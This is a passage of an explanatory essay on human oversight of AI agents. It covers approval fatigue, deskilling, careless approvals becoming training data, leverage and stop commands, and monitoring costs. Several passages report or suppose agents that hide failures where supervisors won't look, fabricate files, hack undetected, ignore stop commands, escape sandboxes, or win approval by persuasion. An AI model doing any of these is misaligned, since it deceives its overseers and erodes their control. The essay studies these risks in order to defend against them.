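| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
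| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester's approval therefore carried little information. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so even if they had approved every safe one, an approval would have raised the odds that a command was safe by a factor of only 1/0.864, or about 1.16. If one command in 100 is dangerous, then about one in 116 approved commands is still dangerous. The same calculation for the automated check gives one in 900 at best.

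The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second line of defence. They blocked 14.6% of the commands that the check caught but only 5.2% of those it missed, perhaps because a command that the check misses is also hard for a person to recognise. Together, the testers and the check would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. If one command in 100 is dangerous, people would have to answer about 17,500 prompts to stop one dangerous command that the check had missed.

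Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This drop is consistent with *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether testers were randomly assigned to see the command early or late.

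These failures differ from the ones Green describes. The command was clearly dangerous and the testers were professionals, so they didn't have to outguess a better predictor. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power and probably enough knowledge, but lacked the attention or the motivation to use them.

### Prompts and plans

Data from ordinary use are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands that an attentive user would also approve. However, users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval.

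One explanation is that users see a plan just after setting the goal, when they still have it in mind and can see how the steps fit together. A prompt for a single command interrupts other work and shows one step without the rest. But the two figures measure somewhat different things. People often reject a plan because they would prefer another design, not because they see a danger, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a harmful step.

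### How far the test can be trusted

Anthropic has an interest in the result because it built the check that won the comparison and sells the agent. It reports that business customers who adopt auto mode propose about 25% more code changes. The exact numbers warrant some caution until an independent group repeats the experiment, which would be fairly easy. With 1,053 testers, chance alone accounts for an error of only about two percentage points in the 13.6%.

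The test environment is a bigger problem, because the testers had nothing of their own at stake. A developer whose own database is about to be deleted has more reason to read the prompt. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and they encountered a dangerous command in every session. Real users encounter such commands far less often and may expect them less.

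Anthropic's data from real sessions are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The sample also covers only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

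The experiment also gives no false alarm rate, which matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Customers keep auto mode on, which suggests that it doesn't block too much, but a full comparison would need both the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

Even if the true rate for attentive owners were three times higher, they would miss more than half of the dangerous commands. Anthropic has made auto mode the default on most of its plans, but it hasn't removed people entirely. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, so the user takes over in the sessions where the check has blocked the most commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

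### The slower loss of skill

Approvers recover from fatigue after a rest, but lost skill takes longer to rebuild, and they may not notice that it has gone. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operators then get little practice, and less as the automation improves, yet the cases that reach them are the unusual ones that require the most skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training their operators.

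Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where, in late 2021, doctors began using an AI tool to spot polyps in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared only examinations done without the tool, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

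The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Before the tool arrived, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found them in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

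The study was observational, so the tool may not have caused the whole drop. The patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods, and there was no comparison group of centres that never got the tool. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practised thousands of times, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive when they worked without help, which would be easier to reverse. Either way, the result is worrying for anyone who expects people to take over smoothly when the software is absent or wrong.

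### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise agents. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do, so somebody has to judge its actions while it runs. This takes concentration, expertise in the task and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing. But a person who hands the task to an agent spends less time looking for evidence, comparing options and questioning conclusions, and so gets less practice at the skills needed to supervise it.

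They cite research in which experienced developers fell back on shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. This makes the 39% of rejected plans less reassuring, because a user may examine a plan closely, approve it, and then fail to notice when the agent departs from it. Beginners, meanwhile, may never acquire the skills that experts are losing.

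The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence concerns people who use AI to write, study or code, and some of it is self-reported. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI is only initial evidence. The evidence supports the claim that people get worse at work they no longer do, but it gives less support to the stronger claim that approving an agent's actions is itself harmful. A supervisor at the firm who still processed some invoices by hand might lose little skill. To settle this, researchers would have to follow supervisors of agents for months and test how many errors they catch. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research of this general kind.

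### Careless approvals as training data

Poor supervision could also make the agents worse. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve of them. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop that could follow:

1. A tired supervisor approves quickly, and accepts any explanation that reads well.
2. The developer counts the approval as a success.
3. Training favours whatever gets approved, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
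4. The next supervisor sees fewer reasons to stop and think, and approves even faster.

The training signal weakens as reviewers block fewer dangerous actions. Suppose an agent gets 1 point in training for an approved action and 0 for a refused one, and reviewers approve 97% of safe actions, so a safe action averages 0.97 points. A dangerous action averages 0.11 points if the reviewer blocks 89% of dangerous actions, 0.86 if the reviewer blocks 13.6%, and 0.95 if the reviewer blocks 5%. Now suppose a dangerous shortcut gets another 0.05 points because it finishes more tasks. Training still favours the safe action with the first two reviewers, but with the third it favours the shortcut, by 1.00 to 0.97.

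Human control can erode without anyone intending it. The trouble starts whenever people approve an agent's actions without checking them carefully, and careful checking is harder to count than approvals. Mitchell and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that an agent could predict what its supervisor won't inspect and hide its failures there. Other researchers have found that agents sometimes conceal failures, for example by fabricating a file they could not obtain.

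Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and they give no example of a developer whose agents got worse in this way. A developer can break the loop by independently checking whether the approved actions were correct. Developers also increasingly replace human feedback with feedback from other models, which would limit the damage from careless approvals but also reduce the influence of careful ones.

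### Will people and tools adapt?

One reply is that these difficulties are temporary. People learned how far to trust search engines, and they may learn the same about agents. Mitchell and colleagues answer that authorising an agent's actions demands more of a person than evaluating the pages a search engine returns. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Users are adapting, but not always in helpful ways, and many have loosened their permission settings to see fewer prompts.

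Another reply is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that clearer explanations don't help a supervisor who is too tired to read them, and may make her trust a wrong answer. Tools that take over some of the checking look more promising, since Anthropic's check was not subject to fatigue. With such tools, the supervisor no longer has to catch every dangerous action, but she does need to know what the check tends to miss.

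Mitchell and colleagues object to the bolder reply that well-aligned agents won't need supervision, on the grounds that it relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. Alignment training that depends on the approval of inattentive people may also produce agents that merely please them.

### Which remedies have been tested

Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen remedies, drawn mostly from earlier research, and recommend using several together. They did not test the list themselves. Experiments support some of the remedies, but mainly for older kinds of automation.

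The simplest idea is to ask people for fewer, better-chosen decisions. An agent can do routine work within fixed bounds, present related changes together, and leave mechanical checks to software. Suppose the firm's agents send its five supervisors 1,000 approval prompts a day. Each supervisor gets 200, or one every 2.4 minutes of an eight-hour day. If only new bank details and unusually large sums required approval, each supervisor might get four prompts a day and would have time to phone the supplier.

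Sterz and colleagues describe a related method that researchers have tested on classification tasks. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. On certain tasks, the combined decisions were more accurate when people had to choose from the set. These tasks had a known list of answers, which an agent's work usually lacks.

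Experiments also support making people think before they see the machine's answer. The supervisor might record whether she would pay an invoice before she learns what the agent recommends. Green cites studies in which such steps improved the decisions people and machines made together, but Sterz and colleagues note that people accept the system less readily. The method also takes time, so a firm could use it only for a small share of decisions.

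Training helps somewhat, especially if it exposes people to the system's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that such exposure can make people better at finding errors later. But Green's review suggests that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

A good flight-simulator experiment tested rotation. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people watch an automated engine monitor while they did other tasks. At first, all the groups were poor at noticing when it failed. Some participants then did the monitoring themselves for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they noticed significantly more failures than participants who had never taken over. This shows a gain in attention within a few hours. The experiment didn't test whether regular manual work preserves a supervisor's skill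 over years, though practice probably helps.

Planted errors can first be used to measure how often supervisors catch mistakes. Anthropic's experiment used them this way, and airports test luggage screeners with fake images of weapons. The firm could insert a false payment request into each supervisor's queue once a day, with software that prevents any money from moving. A month of this gives only a rough estimate, since a supervisor who catches 10 of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere between 30% and 70%. Pooling the results of all five supervisors narrows the range to about 40% to 60%. A firm can respond to a low score with a break, a change of task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such data can come to be used for workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without supervising any better.

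The evidence is thinner for remedies that change the job itself, such as enforced breaks, shorter shifts, and rewards for careful review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and job-design research to suggest how overseers' work could be more motivating, but it doesn't test whether the changes help them catch more errors. Separating roles so that nobody approves work they profit from removes an obvious conflict of interest and is easy to arrange in a firm with five supervisors. Green's rule would require the firm to test any such arrangement before relying on it, which it could do fairly easily by planting errors for reviewers to catch.

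## Leverage over agents

A supervisor who catches an error still has to do something about it. How much she can do depends on her *leverage*, the ability to change what agents do soon enough to make a difference and without sacrificing too much. A *lever* is a particular means of doing this, such as a stop command, a spending cap or a revoked password.

This is a working definition, since writers on AI agents don't share a standard one. Adomaitis and Janson, of the Swedish research institute RISE, use "leverage" for the extra room that well-designed agents give people to explore alternatives and steer. Intervenability is closer to the meaning used here. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats reviewing and intervening as inseparable, and argues that people shouldn't have to monitor an AI system in detail or step in routinely.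 The working definition of leverage adds explicit limits on time and cost.

Leverage is narrower than control, since people can stop or redirect their agents and still fail to reach their goals.

### Four tests of a lever

The definition implies four tests:

1. The lever reaches the agents whose behaviour has to change.
2. The person who holds it knows when to use it.
3. It works in time.
4. Using it is affordable.

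A lever can fail the first test without anyone noticing. Suppose the firm with 200 agents and five supervisors has a command that suspends every agent on its list. If a maintenance agent has started two helpers under another department's credentials, the helpers aren't on the list and keep running. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective for AI agents, and that rolling back may be impossible once an agent has taken an irreversible action.

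The second test is whether people know what their agents are doing. The Straits Times' *A ‘human in the loop’ isn’t enough when AI starts acting* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a Reuters report from July that an OpenAI agent went on a hacking spree for days without company officials noticing. OpenAI presumably had several ways to stop the agent, but officials had no reason to use them until they knew about the hacking. Many developers may be in a similar position. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 41 (20%) said they logged or audited what the agents did.

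How late a lever can still work depends on when the harm becomes permanent. If the firm's payments go to the bank at 5 p.m., someone has to suspend the agent before then to keep the money in the account. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks for approval only after it has committed an irreversible action. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool uses it sampled from its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about 800 of the 100,000 actions the firm's agents take each day would be irreversible. A late intervention may still do some good for the rest.

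Using a lever takes up the supervisor's time, interrupts the agents' work and can cause damage. Pausing one agent for ten minutes disrupts almost nothing, whereas suspending all payments for a week could lose the firm its suppliers. Whether an intervention is worthwhile depends on the harm at stake, and as a firm comes to rely on its agents, it needs a stronger reason to stop them. Gardhouse and colleagues add that effective oversight can be so burdensome that it undermines the reason for using agents.

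A lever has to pass all four tests, so moderate weaknesses combine into a serious one. Suppose that when an agent starts doing something harmful, the suspend command can reach it in 95% of cases. A supervisor notices half of those, is in time for 60% of the ones she notices, and judges the stop worthwhile in 80% of the ones she is in time for. She then prevents the harm in about 23% of cases (0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8). Perfecting the command's reach would raise this only to 24%, but noticing 80% of cases instead of half would raise it to 36%. These numbers are invented, but a firm could use its own estimates to decide which improvements to spend money on.

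The answers also differ between kinds of behaviour. A supervisor might have strong leverage over what the agents spend and almost none over what they write to customers.

### Power and dependence

The idea has an ancestor in sociology. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling people powerful without specifying over whom, since power belongs to a relation and not to a person. In his theory, B depends on A more if B cares more about goals that A can help or hinder, and less if B can easily reach those goals some other way. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. His central premise is that the two are equal:

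power of A over B = dependence of B on A

The same holds with A and B exchanged, so two parties can have a great deal of power over each other at once.

Suppose the firm rents its agents from one provider, and switching to another would cost $300,000. The provider can then extract almost any concession that costs the firm less than that. If the firm keeps a second provider ready, so that switching costs only $20,000, the first provider loses most of its power even though it has changed nothing.

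Emerson treats power as a potential that becomes visible only when one party demands that the other do something it would rather not do. The firm therefore learns little from years of smooth cooperation about who would win a dispute.

He lists four ways to even out an unequal relation. Applied to the firm and its provider, they are:

- The firm can care less about what the provider offers.
- It can cultivate alternatives.
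- It can give the provider more reason to value its business.
- It can join with other customers, so that the provider cannot simply sell to somebody else.

Emerson distinguishes all of these from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its own values so that giving in hurts less. A firm that rewrites its payment policy to match its agents' default settings has fewer conflicts with them, but still depends on them just as much.

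The agents in turn depend on the firm for computing power, credentials and money. This dependence gives the firm leverage even if an agent doesn't want anything in the human sense, as long as it can't continue its task without, for example, the password to an account. Revoking the password works if the agent has no other way into the account, which is Emerson's point about alternatives.

Emerson's theory is about people and groups, so applying it to agents is a stretch, and he left the exact form of dependence to be settled by experiment. The theory also explains only part of leverage. It covers whether the agents depend on the firm enough for a lever to affect them, and whether the firm depends on the agents too much to use it. But a firm can hold the only password to an account and not know that an agent is misusing the account, or can revoke the password an hour too late.

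### Being in the loop and having leverage

A person can be in the loop without leverage, and can have leverage without being in the loop.

| | Leverage | Little or no leverage |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A supervisor phones a supplier about new bank details before approving the payment | A clerk approves every payment the agents propose |
| Not in the loop | An owner never looks, but the bank refuses payments beyond a daily budget | Staff don't notice for days that an agent is hacking |

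The clerk can stop a payment by refusing it, so she has leverage over the agents and can use it in time. But she fails the second test because she never finds out which payments to refuse. If she approves all 200 of the day's requests, the firm sends the same payments it would have sent without her, only later. Most of the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment similarly approved a dangerous command.

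The clerk's position can improve if she has something concrete to check. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has changed, were less likely than others to let through four kinds of sensitive action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. The associations were modest, and may exist only because careful developers both inspect diffs and refuse such actions.

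The absent owner has more control than the clerk, at least over money. If the bank enforces a combined limit of $20,000 a day on all 200 agents, they can spend at most $600,000 in a 30-day month, even if they make mistakes or somebody tricks them. Because the bank applies the limit at the moment of payment, nobody has to notice a problem or respond quickly, so the owner has dealt with the second and third tests in advance.

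Her leverage is narrow, though, because the agents could still spend $20,000 every day on things she doesn't want. If suppliers let the agents buy on credit, the cap fails the first test, because it limits payments but not debts.

### Two hard cases

A supervisor may have a stop button but be afraid to press it. Suppose that stopping all payments for a day costs the firm $40,000 in late fees, and she sees a pattern that she thinks has a 20% chance of being a $500,000 fraud. The expected loss from fraud is $100,000, so the firm should want her to press the button. But she doesn't, because there is an 80% chance that the alarm is false and she will be blamed for costing the firm $40,000.

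An employee who won't press a stop button because she fears punishment for a false alarm still has causal power on Sterz and colleagues' account of oversight, because an option with bad consequences is still an option. Emerson would also count the unused button as power. By the definition of leverage, however, she has none, because the consequences are worse than she is willing to accept. The firm's management could readily make the button usable by promising not to punish reasonable false alarms and keeping that promise. The fourth test therefore has to count the consequences for whoever must act, not only for the organisation. An outsider could check whether a stop button is usable in practice by asking what happened to the last person who pressed it by mistake.

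The other hard case is an agent that stops when told only because it is disposed to obey. If it refused, nothing outside it would make it stop. A person still seems to have leverage over this agent, since they can change what it does quickly and with little effort. Employees mostly stop work for a similar reason, and managers clearly have leverage over them. But managers can also lock out employees who refuse and stop their wages, while the person directing this agent has no such fallback.

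This lever is weak because it works through the thing it is meant to correct. Suppose supervisors send 10,000 stop commands, 100 of them to agents that are pursuing a seriously wrong goal. Those agents ignore 50 of the commands, and all the other commands are obeyed. The agents have then obeyed 99.5% of the time, but only half the time when it mattered most. A long record of obedience would hide this, for the reason Emerson gives.

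An external lever helps a great deal here. If revoking credentials fails in 10% of the bad cases, independently of the agent's disposition, both levers fail in only 5%. But independence is a strong assumption, because an agent that ignores a stop command may also have found other credentials.

### Is control lost, or has it moved?

In February 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how people's habits change as they get used to agents. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had the agent's actions all approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

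Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people still exercise control, but at a different point in the process. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

That may be right, but the two trends don't establish it. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the first trend is people changing a setting they never liked. Experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. They are also an unusual group. The sample covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Nearly all the work was software, which is easier to test than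 most other work.

Only 32% of users' interruptions gave the agent missing context or corrections. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some people interrupted because they had all the help they needed. If the same share holds for experienced users, they give the agent context or corrections mid-task in about 3% of turns.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent analysis of coding sessions that developers had chosen to make public, found a somewhat different pattern. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but they pushed back after the agent had finished for roughly 46% of prompts. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced remained in what users saved. Users clearly had leverage over the result, though they used it late. Late correction is fine for code awaiting review but not for a payment the agent has already made.

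*SWE-chat* also conflicts with Anthropic's data on how often the agent consults its user. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In *SWE-chat*, Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted. The samples differ, and the definitions may too, but the gap is a reason not to rely heavily on agents to stop themselves.

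Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports the view that control has moved. In about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. A model classified the decisions, and the study left out sessions that ran without a person, where people presumably decide less.

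In a survey by Wu and colleagues from August and September 2026, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and there was no sign that they compensated with more safeguards. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because they were completed too quickly. The remaining data are self-reports from volunteers, though respondents seem to have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

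I think control over the direction of the work has mostly moved from single actions to plans and finished results. Control over single dangerous actions seems weaker, and people have handed part of it to software. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions in June 2026 started in a mode that bypasses all permission checks. Since auto mode became the default in August, most new users no longer start by approving each action, so nobody can repeat the February comparison in its original form.

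### Lee: control is not very hard to keep

How worrying this is depends partly on how hard leverage is to keep. The journalist Timothy B. Lee is fairly relaxed about it. His article, Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, dates from mid-2025 and answers a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned that competition might force companies to cut back on human checks. Lee's argument has five premises:

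1. People can give agents routine work and keep the higher-level decisions for themselves.
2. Supervising workers who may have goals of their own is an old problem, and societies have techniques for it that work well enough.
3. These techniques carry over to agents, and some work better. A company can run a fresh copy of an agent for each task, in a sealed-off virtual machine (a "sandbox") that holds only the files it needs.
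4. Organisations handle high-stakes decisions by writing a proposal, reviewing it and only then carrying it out. The last step usually takes so long that review adds little delay.
5. Mistakes in fields such as finance and aviation are so costly that competition won't force firms to abandon review.

Lee doesn't rely on approval prompts. When he tried Claude Code, he often didn't understand what it was asking to do, and he soon gave it blanket permission for many common commands. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reached a similar view in a blog post about Anthropic's automated check. He accepted that the check is better than constant prompting, but he wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

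A reader commenting on Lee's article disputes the third premise. A sandbox works only if the agent can't hack its way out, and approval works only if the agent can't persuade people to approve. The agent might win approval just by producing good plans so reliably that nobody looks for the bad one. Lee writes that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, so his case rests partly on a forecast about how capable agents will become. The OpenAI incident is awkward for his case because it involved poor supervision by a leading AI company, but it doesn't refute him, since he expects some organisations to supervise badly.

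The fourth premise also fits some work better than others. If a factory takes a year to build, a week's review adds about 2% to the construction time. But an agent can pay an invoice in seconds, so almost any human review takes longer than the task. The firm also cannot put its payment agents in a sealed sandbox, because they must reach the bank to be useful. Lee's argument is strongest for slow decisions and for work that people can inspect before it takes effect.

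### Schulman: agents that ask first

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, starts from a more pessimistic premise about incentives in his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He supposes that researchers stay on top of the alignment problem, so that AI systems basically do what people intend, and that these systems outperform people at nearly all jobs. Companies run by AI could then be much faster than companies run by people, which would create strong economic pressure to hand over decisions. The same might apply to armies and governments. People could therefore lose control without any AI system disobeying them.

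Schulman proposes training AI systems to ask a human before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing someone. He calls the proposal preliminary and "deeply flawed". He describes it as a leash, though the model itself enforces it. The human would have to understand the reasons, drawbacks and benefits rather than just click "OK", and the AI might have to teach them the background and even quiz them. Schulman thinks this is feasible with current alignment techniques and already useful, for example against phishing.

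In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

Schulman himself raises two objections. The first is that people will want to remove the leash because it slows things down. The second, which he considers more serious, is that regulators, once involved, would come under pressure to stop AI from doing work it should be able to do, much as a union's lobbying has kept conductors on New York's subway trains.

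The shortage of human attention seems to me a bigger problem. If understanding one decision properly takes 20 minutes, a supervisor can handle 24 in an eight-hour day, and the firm's five supervisors can handle 120. Approving all 800 irreversible actions estimated above would take about 33 people. The firm could raise the threshold for what counts as consequential, but then more of the harm would come from actions below it. Mitchell and colleagues would add that relying on agents weakens the skills these people need, so each decision may take longer to understand over time.

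The leash also depends on the agent's disposition, as in the second hard case. The agent decides when to ask, explains its own proposal and sets the quiz. This could work well if the agent is honest, but otherwise the human may pass the quiz and still know only what the agent chose to teach. Schulman assumes that alignment mostly succeeds, so this doesn't refute his proposal, but the leash cannot replace external levers if alignment fails.

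### Mitchell and colleagues: some agents should not be built

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) takes a harder line on agents than the paper on overseers that two of its authors published eighteen months later. It starts from the premise that autonomy comes in degrees, and describes five levels according to how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, the model chooses between paths, then picks tools, then decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it creates and runs new code.

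Their next premise is that risks to people grow as they give up control. They examine 14 values, including safety, privacy and accuracy. For five of them, such as efficiency and equity, they find that more autonomy can bring benefits as well as risks. For most of the rest, they find that it makes the risks worse.

They then argue that the highest level differs in kind from those below it, where developers decide what code an agent can use and can block dangerous actions in advance. An agent that writes its own code could act in ways nobody foresaw, and might override human control. Since they find no clear benefit from full autonomy, they conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, and that semi-autonomous ones offer a better balance. As a warning, they describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and only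 human cross-checking exposed the error.

Mitchell and colleagues claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit, but they define "fully autonomous" in two ways. In their table, the top level is a model that creates and executes new code. Coding agents now do this routinely, often inside a sandbox and with a person able to stop them, and their benefits are obvious, so the claim is false under this definition. Elsewhere, the paper defines such agents as running their own code "beyond predefined constraints". The claim is much easier to defend under this second definition, but it then doesn't apply to any agent with working constraints, and the question of which constraints are good enough remains open.

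The four tests would lead to a different ban. An agent that writes whatever code it likes in a locked virtual machine may be easier to stop than one that writes no code but has the firm's bank password. A ban on agents that no lever works on would therefore address the concern raised in the paper better than a ban on agents that write code. But it would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can easily see whether an agent writes code but would have to try the levers to find out whether they work.

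## Monitoring

A supervisor needs to know when to use a stop command. For this she depends on monitoring, which means collecting evidence of what agents do and checking it for problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests AI models, defines a system's *monitorability* in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell, from the system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

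### Four things to watch

Suppose 30 of the firm's 200 agents order spare parts, and over several months they have increasingly ordered from one supplier that charges 8% more than the others. A supervisor could look for this in four places.

She could check *single actions* by having software compare each order with the firm's rules before it goes out. This works well for orders that exceed the spending limit or go to an unknown supplier. But it misses the overpriced orders, because they break no rule and each looks reasonable by itself. Like approval prompts, checks on actions also miss whatever an agent fails to do.

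She might learn more from the agent's *written reasoning*. Many models write out intermediate steps before they act, and an agent might have written that it chose this supplier because the website is easier to use. Such text can suggest a motive before the order goes out, but it may leave out what actually led to the order. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

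Agents also write far too much reasoning for people to read. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites a warning that agents produce thousands of words per action. At only 1,000 words per action, the firm's agents would write 100 million words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so the firm would need more than 800 readers.

The firm ultimately cares about *results*, but they come late, and good results can hide a bad method. Here the parts arrive and the machines run, so nothing looks wrong until somebody compares the quarter's spending with market prices.

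*Patterns across agents* would probably expose this problem soonest. If the supplier's share of orders rose from 10% to 70%, anyone who added up the orders would see it. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, give other cases that no single agent's record would reveal. Price collusion takes several agents, and one agent that moves money quickly may be harmless while a vast number doing the same could crash a market. But patterns take time to build up, and one fraudulent payment would not be noticeable in the totals. Some patterns also span companies, so a slight bias shared by many firms' hiring agents may show only when someone looks at all the firms together.

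### Identifiers, live checks and logs

Chan and colleagues use *visibility* to mean information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. They examine three ways to get this information but don't call for adopting any of them immediately.

An *agent identifier* marks an output as coming from an AI agent, and may also show which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a line of data attached to a request. Its designers have to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it and how specific it is. It can also link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's permissions, the underlying model's test results and the people responsible. A supplier who receives a $40,000 order could then see that the agent placing it has permission to spend only $5,000, and phone the firm using the agent.

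*Real-time monitoring* checks an agent's activity as it happens, so it can find only problems that are recognisable at once. Chan and colleagues think it works best for enforcing clear rules, such as usage caps, limits on tools and bans on leaking sensitive data. It can also flag an agent that is becoming unusually influential, for example by making very large transactions or running many sub-agents. The company running the agent could then pause the activity until the user confirms it, much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud.

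*Activity logs* record an agent's inputs and outputs for later study. Investigators can use them to trace a harm to its source and discover new kinds of misbehaviour that live checks should cover. The firm's own logs would show an agent's whole run, and the bank's would show its effect on the accounts. Some harms emerge slowly, so the logs may have to be kept long after the agent is gone.

The main drawback of monitoring is the loss of privacy. As agents take over more of someone's affairs, records of what the agents do reveal more about that person. Chan and colleagues worry that governments or companies could use such records for surveillance, and suggest collecting more detail only where the risk is higher. Live checks can work without stored logs, and some cloud providers had already promised business customers not to keep any, though Google's version of this promise still kept logs for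 72 hours. Deleting logs this quickly protects customers' secrets, but it also means nobody can use them to investigate a harm discovered a week later.

All three measures rely mostly on the companies that run agents for others. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own hardware bypasses these companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that firms renting out computing power could fill part of the gap, since they would notice very large deployments.

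### What people have adopted

Real-time monitoring seems to have spread furthest, at least among AI developers. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that one language model now commonly reviews another's actions, reasoning or both. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) describe AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally. They want independent evaluators to work inside these companies and test the companies' claims about their monitors. The first claim they list is coverage, meaning that monitors run wherever the company uses agents.

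Logging practices are less consistent. Some AI companies keep hundreds of millions of transcripts, but most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey did not report keeping any logs. Agent identifiers appear to be the least widely adopted, since Bengio and colleagues were still recommending in 2026 that each agent get its own identity. Regulators are probably worse informed than companies. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that existing mechanisms for intermittent oversight don't equip regulators to oversee agents effectively or intervene where necessary.

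Taylor and colleagues also found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than AISI had anticipated.

### 509 alarms a day

Even a good monitor can overwhelm the people who answer its alarms. Suppose the firm's agents take 100,000 actions each day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

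| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 500 | 99,490 | 99,990 |
| Total | 509 | 99,491 | 100,000 |

Only 9 of the 509 alarms are real. Reviewing them all at three minutes each takes about 25 hours, which is more than three of the five supervisors can work in a day.

The cause is the rarity of harm. If a share *p* of all actions is harmful, and the monitor catches a share *c* of the harmful actions and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

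*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

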